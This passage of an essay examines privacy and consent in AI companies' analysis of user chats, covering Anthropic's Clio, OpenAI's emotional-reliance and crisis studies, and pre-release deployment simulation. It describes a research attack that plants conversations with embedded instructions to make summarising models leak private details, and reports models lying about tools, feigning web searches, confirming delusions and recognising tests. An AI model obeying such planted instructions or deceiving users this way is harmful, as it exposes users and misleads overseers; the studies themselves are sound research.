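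The monitoring before the 2024 US elections is more troubling. A model picked out conversations related to American politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and Clio grouped them into clusters for the Trust and Safety team. Most were benign, such as explanations of how the political system works. Some clusters led staff to read conversations and remove accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Someone who asked Claude how to register to vote may therefore have been included in a political sample that staff could trace to accounts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misused the sample, but a government might take an interest in it, and the outside experts Anthropic consulted about Clio raised the issue of government access to data.

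Research runs can also lead to enforcement. When a run reveals violations, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated findings to its Safeguards team. The findings contain no account names, but investigators can use them to work out what to look for.

### Who is covered, and whether they can refuse

The results published in 2024 came from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. Anthropic left out business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and customers who use Claude through its API, which connects Claude to other companies' software. Safety runs also cover some API traffic. Both the published results and the safety runs exclude organisations with zero data retention agreements. In the 2026 pilot, all conversations came from the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max).

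Consumers have no evident way to opt out of Clio. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes both the research version and the version that staff can link to accounts, and mentions no opt-out from either. For METR's study of Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic sampled only users who had opted in to the use of their data for improving its models. Anthropic describes no such limit for the half a million Claude.ai conversations that Stanford and Oxford studied. Users who haven't allowed their data to be used for improving models therefore can't assume that their chats stay out of Clio.

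Tamkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's privacy policy as their permission, since it lets the company analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. This is notice without consent. Their discussion of ethics is longer than most, and fairly candid. They concede that several safeguards might fail on the same conversation, and that a finding about a community could harm its members even if nobody can identify them. They also acknowledge that enforcement could penalise innocent users and that some people may find the whole system invasive. Their remedies include repeated audits, access controls, human judgement before any account is removed, and openness about what Clio does. They justify Clio mainly by its public value, arguing that society needs to know how people use AI and that Anthropic publishes findings its competitors could exploit.

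Anthropic's researchers consulted experts on privacy and civil liberties and made changes in response. But they mention no ethics board, and although they discuss users' trust at some length, they never consider asking users.

### Testing the privacy claim

In the original audit, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditing model score 5,000 conversations at successive stages, with a score of 1 or 2 indicating private information. About 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. None of the final clusters did, and almost all of them scored 5. The researchers also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of them with invented private details inserted, and it judged 98% correctly.

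Those are good results for normal operation. But the same kind of model both filters the output and checks that the filter worked, so the audit will miss any type of leak that such models fail to detect.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic therefore brought in privacy specialists from Imperial College London, who had two weeks, the full set of clusters and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result.

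The Imperial team worked from published clusters, but an attacker could also plant conversations before the analysis. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tried this on a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Their hypothetical attacker knows a particular person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn her illness. The attacker opens a few accounts and submits conversations that resemble hers, so that Clio groups them with hers. The planted text also contains instructions that induce the summarising models to pass on the detail they should suppress. The attacker's conversations bring the cluster up to the minimum size, even though it contains only one real person.

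The researchers mixed the invented victims' conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess from the known facts alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a cluster revealed the illness, answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. With a weaker family of models, this version answered in 65% of cases and was almost always right. The method also recovered software passwords from more than half of a set of artificial programming conversations.

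Larger datasets protect people considerably. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on the Claude version succeeded for 26% of victims among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's studies use even more conversations. The auditor, however, provided no protection. Across the four model families tested, 163 clusters revealed an illness, and the auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them a perfect score, with the explanation that age, sex and common symptoms identify nobody. Each of those facts identifies nobody on its own, but together they can identify a person to a reader who already knows whom to look for.

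Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward. The attacker would not know when the company would draw its sample, the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from enormous traffic, and staff now read every cluster before releasing it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, that malicious groups already send Claude huge numbers of messages, and that a subtler version of their attack produces clusters that look innocent to a human reader. Kairouz works at Google, a competitor, though this does not affect the measurements. On the evidence so far, Clio's published clusters pose little risk to an ordinary user and slightly more to someone with a determined enemy. That person is protected mainly by the volume of traffic and the secrecy of the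 sampling dates, which Anthropic could lose without any change to Clio itself.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested for a cruder failure, in which summaries quote users directly. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations, 60% of them seeded with traceable strings such as email addresses. Of the 52 clusters containing these strings, 50 leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and redacting summaries automatically reduced the leaks to zero, but also suppressed 22 of the 54 clusters. The redaction program searched for the same patterns Mehta had planted, so the zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Clio's summaries paraphrase conversations, so they mostly avoid this kind of leak.

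### A guarantee instead of a filter

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what any published result can reveal about one record. If an analysis is almost equally likely to produce any given report with or without Marta's conversation in the data, the report reveals almost nothing about her. The analysis achieves this by adding random noise to its results.

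Formally, let M be the analysis, including its noise, and let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single one. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible reports,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε limits how far one conversation can shift the odds, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Marta's conversation was in the data. Ignoring δ, no report could raise that estimate above 73% if ε = 1. A report could raise it above 99% if ε = 5, so a large ε guarantees very little privacy.

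Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system at Google that groups and summarises conversations as Clio does, but under this guarantee. It places the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and adds noise to the size of each cluster before dropping the small ones. A model then labels a sample of the conversations in each remaining cluster with up to five keywords apiece from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, so if 40 conversations were labelled "patient safety", it might record 36 or 43. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat anything Marta wrote.

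This loses a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public dataset. At the loosest privacy setting they tried, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the copy found, and at the strictest only 8%, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A safety team looking for a new kind of harm would learn little from labels like that. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later private method, points out that most earlier work handles each attribute of a conversation separately. But safety researchers usually want combinations, such as bad advice given to people in medical jobs.

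The guarantee was weak at these settings. The values of ε for the separate steps add up to about 5 at the strictest setting and about 17 at the loosest, where the odds could in theory shift by a factor of 24 million. That limit describes the worst case, and Urania did much better in practice. In a test of whether the output revealed the presence of one sensitive conversation among 100, a detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is small, and the scores suggest that neither system leaks much unless someone attacks it. The gap was wider when Annamalai and colleagues used their method to attack a version of Urania with ε = 25. The illnesses it named on the Claude models were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio, because the noise often put an unrelated illness into the description.

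Google has since used Urania on its own users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to the text of requests for making and editing images. The study says the summaries "are not going to contain" sensitive data even if the keywords do, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, so it would weaken steadily if Marta came back every night for a month with the same worry.

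### Whether aggregation replaces consent

The best argument that it does starts from the definition of differential privacy. If a report would have come out almost the same without Marta's conversation, publishing it has almost no effect on her, and it is hard to see what she would be consenting to. In practice, Clio comes close to this for most people, and it exposes far less than full text with the names removed. A US ethics board applying the Common Rule could reasonably decide that such a study poses minimal risk and waive consent.

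But the argument applies only to the report. Liu and colleagues point out that differential privacy does not reduce the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place. Anthropic still holds Marta's words and can use them in a safety run that leads back to her account. Even a perfect guarantee about published clusters would leave her exposed to a data breach or a court order.

Aggregation does not protect her from the consequences of the findings either. If a study showed that dialysis nurses often hide their mistakes, her employer might start watching all of them more closely. It might do so whether or not her conversation was in the sample, which is why differential privacy does not count this as a loss of privacy. She might still object to having contributed to the study. People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to exposure, such as not wanting to work unpaid on a company's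 product, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's insights may be used to improve Anthropic's products. Mehta adds that people may stop asking chatbots about abuse or addiction if they fear appearing in published statistics, even if the statistics do not identify them.

Aggregation greatly reduces the harm, which makes it easier to justify studying conversations without asking each person. It doesn't justify including people who object. It even weakens the usual excuse for including them, because a method designed to give nearly the same answer without any one person can easily leave out the few who object. If many people opted out, the results could become misleading, since those with sensitive problems might opt out at higher rates.

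Mehta recommends letting people opt out of such analysis. Letting them opt out only of research runs would satisfy most objectors and leave enforcement intact. If users had been able to opt out of safety runs, the spammers Clio caught would have done so. Anthropic can filter a study by users' privacy settings, as it did when sampling for METR, although the programmers in that sample had agreed to help improve Claude and nobody had asked them about METR.

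## Emotional reliance and harm: studies by OpenAI, MIT and Anthropic

Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, about loneliness, a violent partner or thoughts of suicide. They would hate a stranger to read these conversations, but these are also the conversations where a bad answer can do the most damage, so the safety case for studying them is unusually strong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic have both analysed such conversations on a large scale without asking the users. OpenAI also helped run a trial on the same subject with people who had agreed to take part, so the two approaches can be compared.

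### Three million conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier or emotionally dependent on it.

In the first, OpenAI's researchers used a language model to classify over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage attachment. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day of the study.

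The model answered a fixed set of questions about each transcript. Five were broad, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence. If the model answered yes to one, it also answered the narrower questions linked to it. These 20 narrower questions included whether the user preferred confiding in the chatbot to confiding in people, and whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey". Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the answers. But they linked the answers to internal user identifiers so that they could follow the same people for up to three months.

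Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional involvement. The most affected tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's behaviour changed little over the three months, though a small group became steadily more involved. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives had caused this.

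OpenAI relied on its user data policy for permission. It also surveyed some users and received 4,076 responses. The researchers matched survey answers to conversation labels through user identifiers and found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more affection in their conversations. Respondents had volunteered their answers, but the paper mentions no separate permission for the matching.

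### A thousand volunteers

The second study was a randomised trial, which an ethics board approved in advance. The researchers recruited 2,539 people who gave informed consent, and offered them $100 for finishing. Each received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The analysis included the 981 people who completed enough of the conversations and questionnaires.

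*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a voice instructed to be warm and expressive, or a voice instructed to be formal and distant. They also assigned some participants a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, assigned others an impersonal one, and let the rest talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use of it.

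For the same amount of use, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The differences were tiny, with regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and they faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. Talking about personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than choosing their own topics did.

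Time spent with the chatbot mattered more, and people who used it longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers set only a minimum, and participants chose how far to exceed it. Those who saw little of other people at the start tended to use the chatbot more, so heavy use may be partly a symptom of isolation. The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. Participants were on average slightly less lonely after four weeks, but Fang and colleagues accept that the season or the holidays might explain that.

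### What each design could show

The two studies seemed to disagree about voice. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where the researchers chose who got voice, these signs were most common in text conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional connection tend to choose voice. Logs of ordinary conversations alone could not have shown whether that preference or voice itself caused the difference.

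The trial therefore corrected a mistake that researchers could easily have made from the three million conversations alone. Because participants had consented, the researchers could also collect information that OpenAI doesn't normally collect, such as participants' sex, their previous use of companion chatbots and how they felt from week to week, and examine more closely what they said.

But the trial included few people, if any, like the heaviest users in the logs. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, participants scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Phang and colleagues add that assigning topics and voices probably reduced emotional use, since people normally choose such use themselves. Only the logs could show that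 a small minority of users accounts for much of it.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of harms. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each harm. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that a government agency is following him, tell him whether he is a good person, or write messages that he sends to his girlfriend unchanged.

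They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations on Anthropic's consumer plans from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most of those about programming, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for the three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same scale to rate four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to Claude, dependence on Claude, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

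For distorted beliefs, leaving a minor error uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. The instructions tell the model to weigh how much is at stake, how confident Claude sounded, how often it happened and whether the user pushed back, and not to count role-play. One example describes a user who thinks a neighbour is spying on him through his television because the screen flickers. If Claude tells him this is quite possible and that he should unplug the set, the conversation counts as moderate even if this happens only once.

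Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

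Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, often sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has no particular reason to return and say so.

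The most troubling result is that conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds, received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers analysed over 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Even conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false were rated better than average. Only those in which users had acted or judged against their own values were rated worse, probably because many of these users were expressing regret. A developer that trains a model to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The ratings don't show whether users would have preferred a more careful answer, since nobody offered them one.

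These findings weaken the case for waiting for complaints instead of studying logs. A user who doesn't know that Claude has misled her won't report it, and has no reason to volunteer her conversation as an example.

The rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise. To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable for a rough picture, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the model wrongly finds something that occurs once in 1,300. The first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe.

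No human read the main sample. The 50 conversations that people did read came from feedback data, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary conversations. According to the paper, nobody viewed user data without permission, so Anthropic evidently counts submitting feedback as permission. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about her marriage may not expect a researcher to read the rest of the conversation.

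Privacy rules also restricted the researchers to single conversations, so unlike OpenAI, they couldn't watch one person's dependence grow over several months. They acknowledge that this matters because small losses of independence can accumulate. In the feedback data, troubling conversations became more common during 2025, especially from about June. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started giving feedback. Following individuals would have helped to answer that, but it would also have revealed more about them to the researchers.

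### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. It also reported the effects of an update to GPT-5, the default model at the time.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
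| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real conversations | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. So each week about 1.2 million people wrote messages that suggested suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

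To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad answers, had outside clinicians check them, and searched real conversations for matches. OpenAI does not give the detector's error rates in its post, but it warns that false positives are unavoidable when the conversations it is looking for are so rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially. They are good enough to show that the problem involves a great many people, but not to show whether it is growing.

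OpenAI then trained the model to encourage contact with other people, avoid endorsing delusions and detect indirect hints of suicidal thoughts. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' answers. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, partly because OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and measured the result. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement than OpenAI measured in real use, although they compared the new model with a different earlier model than OpenAI did. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71–77% of answers, so even experts sometimes disagree about how the model should respond.

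Real conversations were useful partly because some failures don't appear in short tests. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that OpenAI's filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rate it as less severe than it is. For the October update, OpenAI built a test from long, realistic conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. It estimates that its latest models behaved reliably in over 95% of them.

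The update is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position on consent. Phang and colleagues hold that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should opt in to it. OpenAI asked the trial's 2,539 recruits before giving some of them a more formal voice, but it changed how the default model treats people in distress, and measured the results on their conversations, without asking anyone. Michelle Meyer's defence of Facebook's experiment applies here, because the change to everyone could have done more harm than the trial, yet only the trial needed permission. It would be unreasonable to demand individual consent for every repair to a model, but OpenAI could have tried the new version on people who had agreed before giving it to everyone else.

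### Would asking lose the people at risk?

The main argument against requiring consent is that the people in most danger would be missing from the results. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone hiding her state from everyone she knows might well refuse to let researchers see it. Sharma and colleagues found one cluster of people in acute suicidal crisis who rejected crisis lines and all other human contact, often angrily. Few of them seem likely to sign up for a study.

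This kind of selection bias can be severe. Suppose 1% of users are dangerously dependent on a chatbot, and that half of other users would join a study but only a tenth of the dependent ones would. A study that invited 10,000 people would enroll 4,950 ordinary users and 10 dependent ones. Its estimate of the rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure, and inviting ten times as many people would not correct the error.

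Even if nobody refused to take part, a trial of 981 users would be too small to study people who show signs of suicidal planning. At OpenAI's rate, a random sample of that size would include one or two such people in a given week.

Nobody knows how strong the bias would be in practice. Phang and colleagues warn that their survey may have this bias, but neither they nor Sharma and colleagues measured which users refuse. Some lonely people might be glad to be asked, and 1,743 of the survey responses came from power users. A developer could measure the bias by asking a random group of users for permission and comparing those who agreed with the whole group. But it would have to classify the whole group's conversations at least once, including those of users who refused.

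The argument is strong when the aim is to count, because an accurate count depends on a representative sample. But to repair a model, developers mostly need examples of what goes wrong, and these don't have to be representative. A safety team might learn more about bad answers from a hundred people who have recovered from a crisis and agree to share their conversations than from a million labels. Those conversations might miss a new kind of failure, which a broad automated search is better at finding.

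### Would they be able to object?

The opposing argument concerns the same people. The scale used by Sharma and colleagues defines severe vulnerability partly by severely compromised capacity. Someone in that state won't study a privacy policy or look for a setting, so an opt-out protects them less than it protects calm, well-informed users. They also have more to lose if their words leak. Researchers would therefore be taking the most sensitive material from the people least able to object.

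People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they fear that someone will read their conversations, and some of them would have no substitute for it. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence, the user appeared to have no functioning human support. A study that scared these people away would harm them even if its results helped others.

But this argument doesn't show that asking for consent would protect them. A person whose judgement is badly impaired can't weigh a consent form properly either, and may click "agree" just to get back to the conversation. She needs protections that don't depend on her doing anything, such as a rule that no human reads her words and an independent reviewer who can refuse the study. OpenAI consulted many clinicians, but its post describes their work on the model's answers and mentions nobody responsible for representing the people whose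 conversations it counted.

Both arguments can be right, because the first concerns whom a study must include and the second concerns how researchers should treat them. Automated counting without individual consent is defensible for this subject if someone outside the company checks the plan. Researchers do need consent to run an experiment that changes how a chatbot treats distressed people, or to have a person read those people's words. In these cases, a developer can more often study only the people who agree, and a mistake could do a user real harm.

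### What a researcher owes someone in danger

A psychologist who finds a suicide plan in a participant's questionnaire can telephone the participant, but Sharma and colleagues could not contact the people whose conversations they studied. A model read the conversations, and the researchers saw its one-paragraph description of a group of suicidal people who were refusing help. By then the conversations were over, and the description did not show who had written them.

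Blaming researchers for failing to do what they couldn't do may be less unfair than it seems, because they chose the method and the companies could have identified the users. OpenAI attached its labels to user identifiers, although the researchers did not connect these to any other account information. Anthropic can trace the results of its safety runs to accounts. Research data is anonymous partly because the company follows a rule, and someone has to decide whether danger to life justifies breaking it.

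There are good reasons to keep the rule for research. The analysis usually comes too late to help, and many of the flags are wrong. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a company would have to contact over a million people a week to reach everyone with signs of suicidal planning. A stranger would ask some of them about their mental health because of a song lyric or a novel. People who refuse to call a crisis line might stop writing if they expected someone to call them.

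Reading users' messages also does not ensure that anyone gets help. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI also has safeguards that are supposed to alert parents when a teenager may be suicidal, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they did not.

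The chatbot itself is better placed to help, since it is present at the moment of danger and can respond without the user's name. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, and was planning to let users add trusted contacts. Adding a trusted contact lets a user consent in advance by deciding, while she is well, whom the company should tell if she becomes unwell. This respects her wishes better than a researcher's later decision on her behalf could.

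Researchers who work with anonymous data therefore have a duty to the people in it to quickly fix whatever the study shows to be failing, because the next person in the same state will use the same model. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it published its figures together with a changed model. Sharma and colleagues recommend working with clinicians to develop new tests of how models treat people in crisis, but leave this to future work. Researchers should also decide before they start what they will do if they find a continuing danger, and the company should tell users what that is. Users can't rely on a promise that nobody will ever trace a conversation if a frightening enough result would lead someone to trace it.

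The case for identifying a user is much stronger when the danger is to someone else, because a possible victim has agreed to nothing and gains nothing from the user's privacy. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. Identifying such users is a job for the staff who enforce the company's rules and can already look up accounts. If researchers did it too, users would have good reason to doubt that a study of their conversations was anonymous. Condon reports pressure on OpenAI over both safety and privacy, with criticism of ChatGPT for allegedly encouraging suicidal users and scrutiny of how the company uses its customers' health data.

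## Testing new models on real conversations, and on conversations given with consent

The studies of emotional reliance and disempowerment examined models that the public was already using. Developers would rather find a model's faults before release, and OpenAI now looks for them partly by having an unreleased model answer messages that people sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described this method and how well it worked in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They also tried it on conversations that users had agreed to make public, so their results show roughly how much private conversations add.

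### Replaying conversations with a new model

Developers usually test a new model on prompts somebody wrote, or picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Williams and colleagues see three weaknesses in this. The prompts may cover only the failures somebody thought of. They are harder than ordinary messages, so they don't show how often a failure will happen in public use. Models can also sometimes tell they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

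OpenAI calls its alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grading model counts how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast for the model's public use.
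5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader examines real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose the sample included the conversation of Marta Kowal, the fictional dialysis nurse. The simulation would keep her account of the fainting patient and her question about reporting it, delete the old model's bad advice, and record what the new model advised. A Clio-style summary would not work here, because the new model has to answer her actual words. The method therefore relies on de-identification to protect her privacy, but her colleagues would still recognise her story if they saw it. The method also tests only one reply. The researchers tried simulating longer exchanges, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

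The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with four successive versions of GPT-5. All came from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI assumes this permission unless the user opts out. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, Enterprise and API customers, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the analysis, and the paper reports only rates and statistical comparisons.

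OpenAI therefore already does this research without the people who object. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has used the results in release decisions, so it evidently considers the remaining data good enough. That weakens any claim that safety research must include everyone. But the results can't show whether the objectors' conversations go wrong more often, because the researchers checked their forecasts against the same restricted group of users.

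### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, both methods made forecasts in 13 cases where the true rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models gave a bad answer to its prompts, so it predicted no change. Both methods use private conversations, so this result shows the advantage of choosing conversations at random but doesn't show that they have to be private.

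For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are five of them, per 100,000 answers:

| | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
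| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation predicted that lies about tools, such as inventing a search result, would triple, and this forecast was very accurate. It also predicted a slight fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance, but these became two and a half times as common.

Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had (p = 0.66). It was closer to the truth for 11 of the 20. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight of 11 cases, but this is of limited help because a safety team doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The result isn't an argument against using private data, because the simpler assumption also depended on it. OpenAI had measured the old rates in private conversations.

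Williams and colleagues report that they registered their predictions before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, then improved the method and replaced the predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. After the corrections, the simulation still beat Challenging Prompts on GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections too late.

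### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new fault, "calculator hacking", in which it sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The researchers later found this fault by running their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. They know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. The result is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common fault.

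The simulation then underestimated how often the same fault would occur in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Simply assuming the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Most of the worst errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real ChatGPT, rather than from the conversations. The researchers found this by having GPT-5.4 answer messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4. Since the users and their messages now matched the model, any remaining error had to come from the software differences. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI could therefore remove its worst errors through better engineering, without collecting anything more from users.

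OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, so developers still need tests designed to provoke it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. To compare how recognisable different tests were, the researchers showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from ordinary use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests.

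This is probably the simulation's clearest advantage, although the comparison exaggerates it. The conventional tests included mathematics competition problems and programming exercises, which GPT-5.2 recognised largely from their format. OpenAI also says that many of its older tests use real conversations and avoid this problem.

A more direct measure is how often the model's reasoning mentions that its alignment might be under evaluation. For GPT-5.2, this happened in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 1.2% of tests for reward hacking, in which a model games its task, and 27% of tests for scheming. A safety team has good reason to prefer realistic conversations, but it doesn't have to take them from people who were never asked. The researchers did not report how often models recognise replayed conversations from volunteers.

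### WildChat, a public substitute

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in exchange for their conversations. They hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and programs, and visitors needed no account. On the first screen, the researchers explained what data they would collect, that they might publish it or use it for research and product development, and that they would keep it for as long as necessary. Visitors had to accept these terms, then confirm in a second message that their data could be published or shared, before they could use either chatbot.

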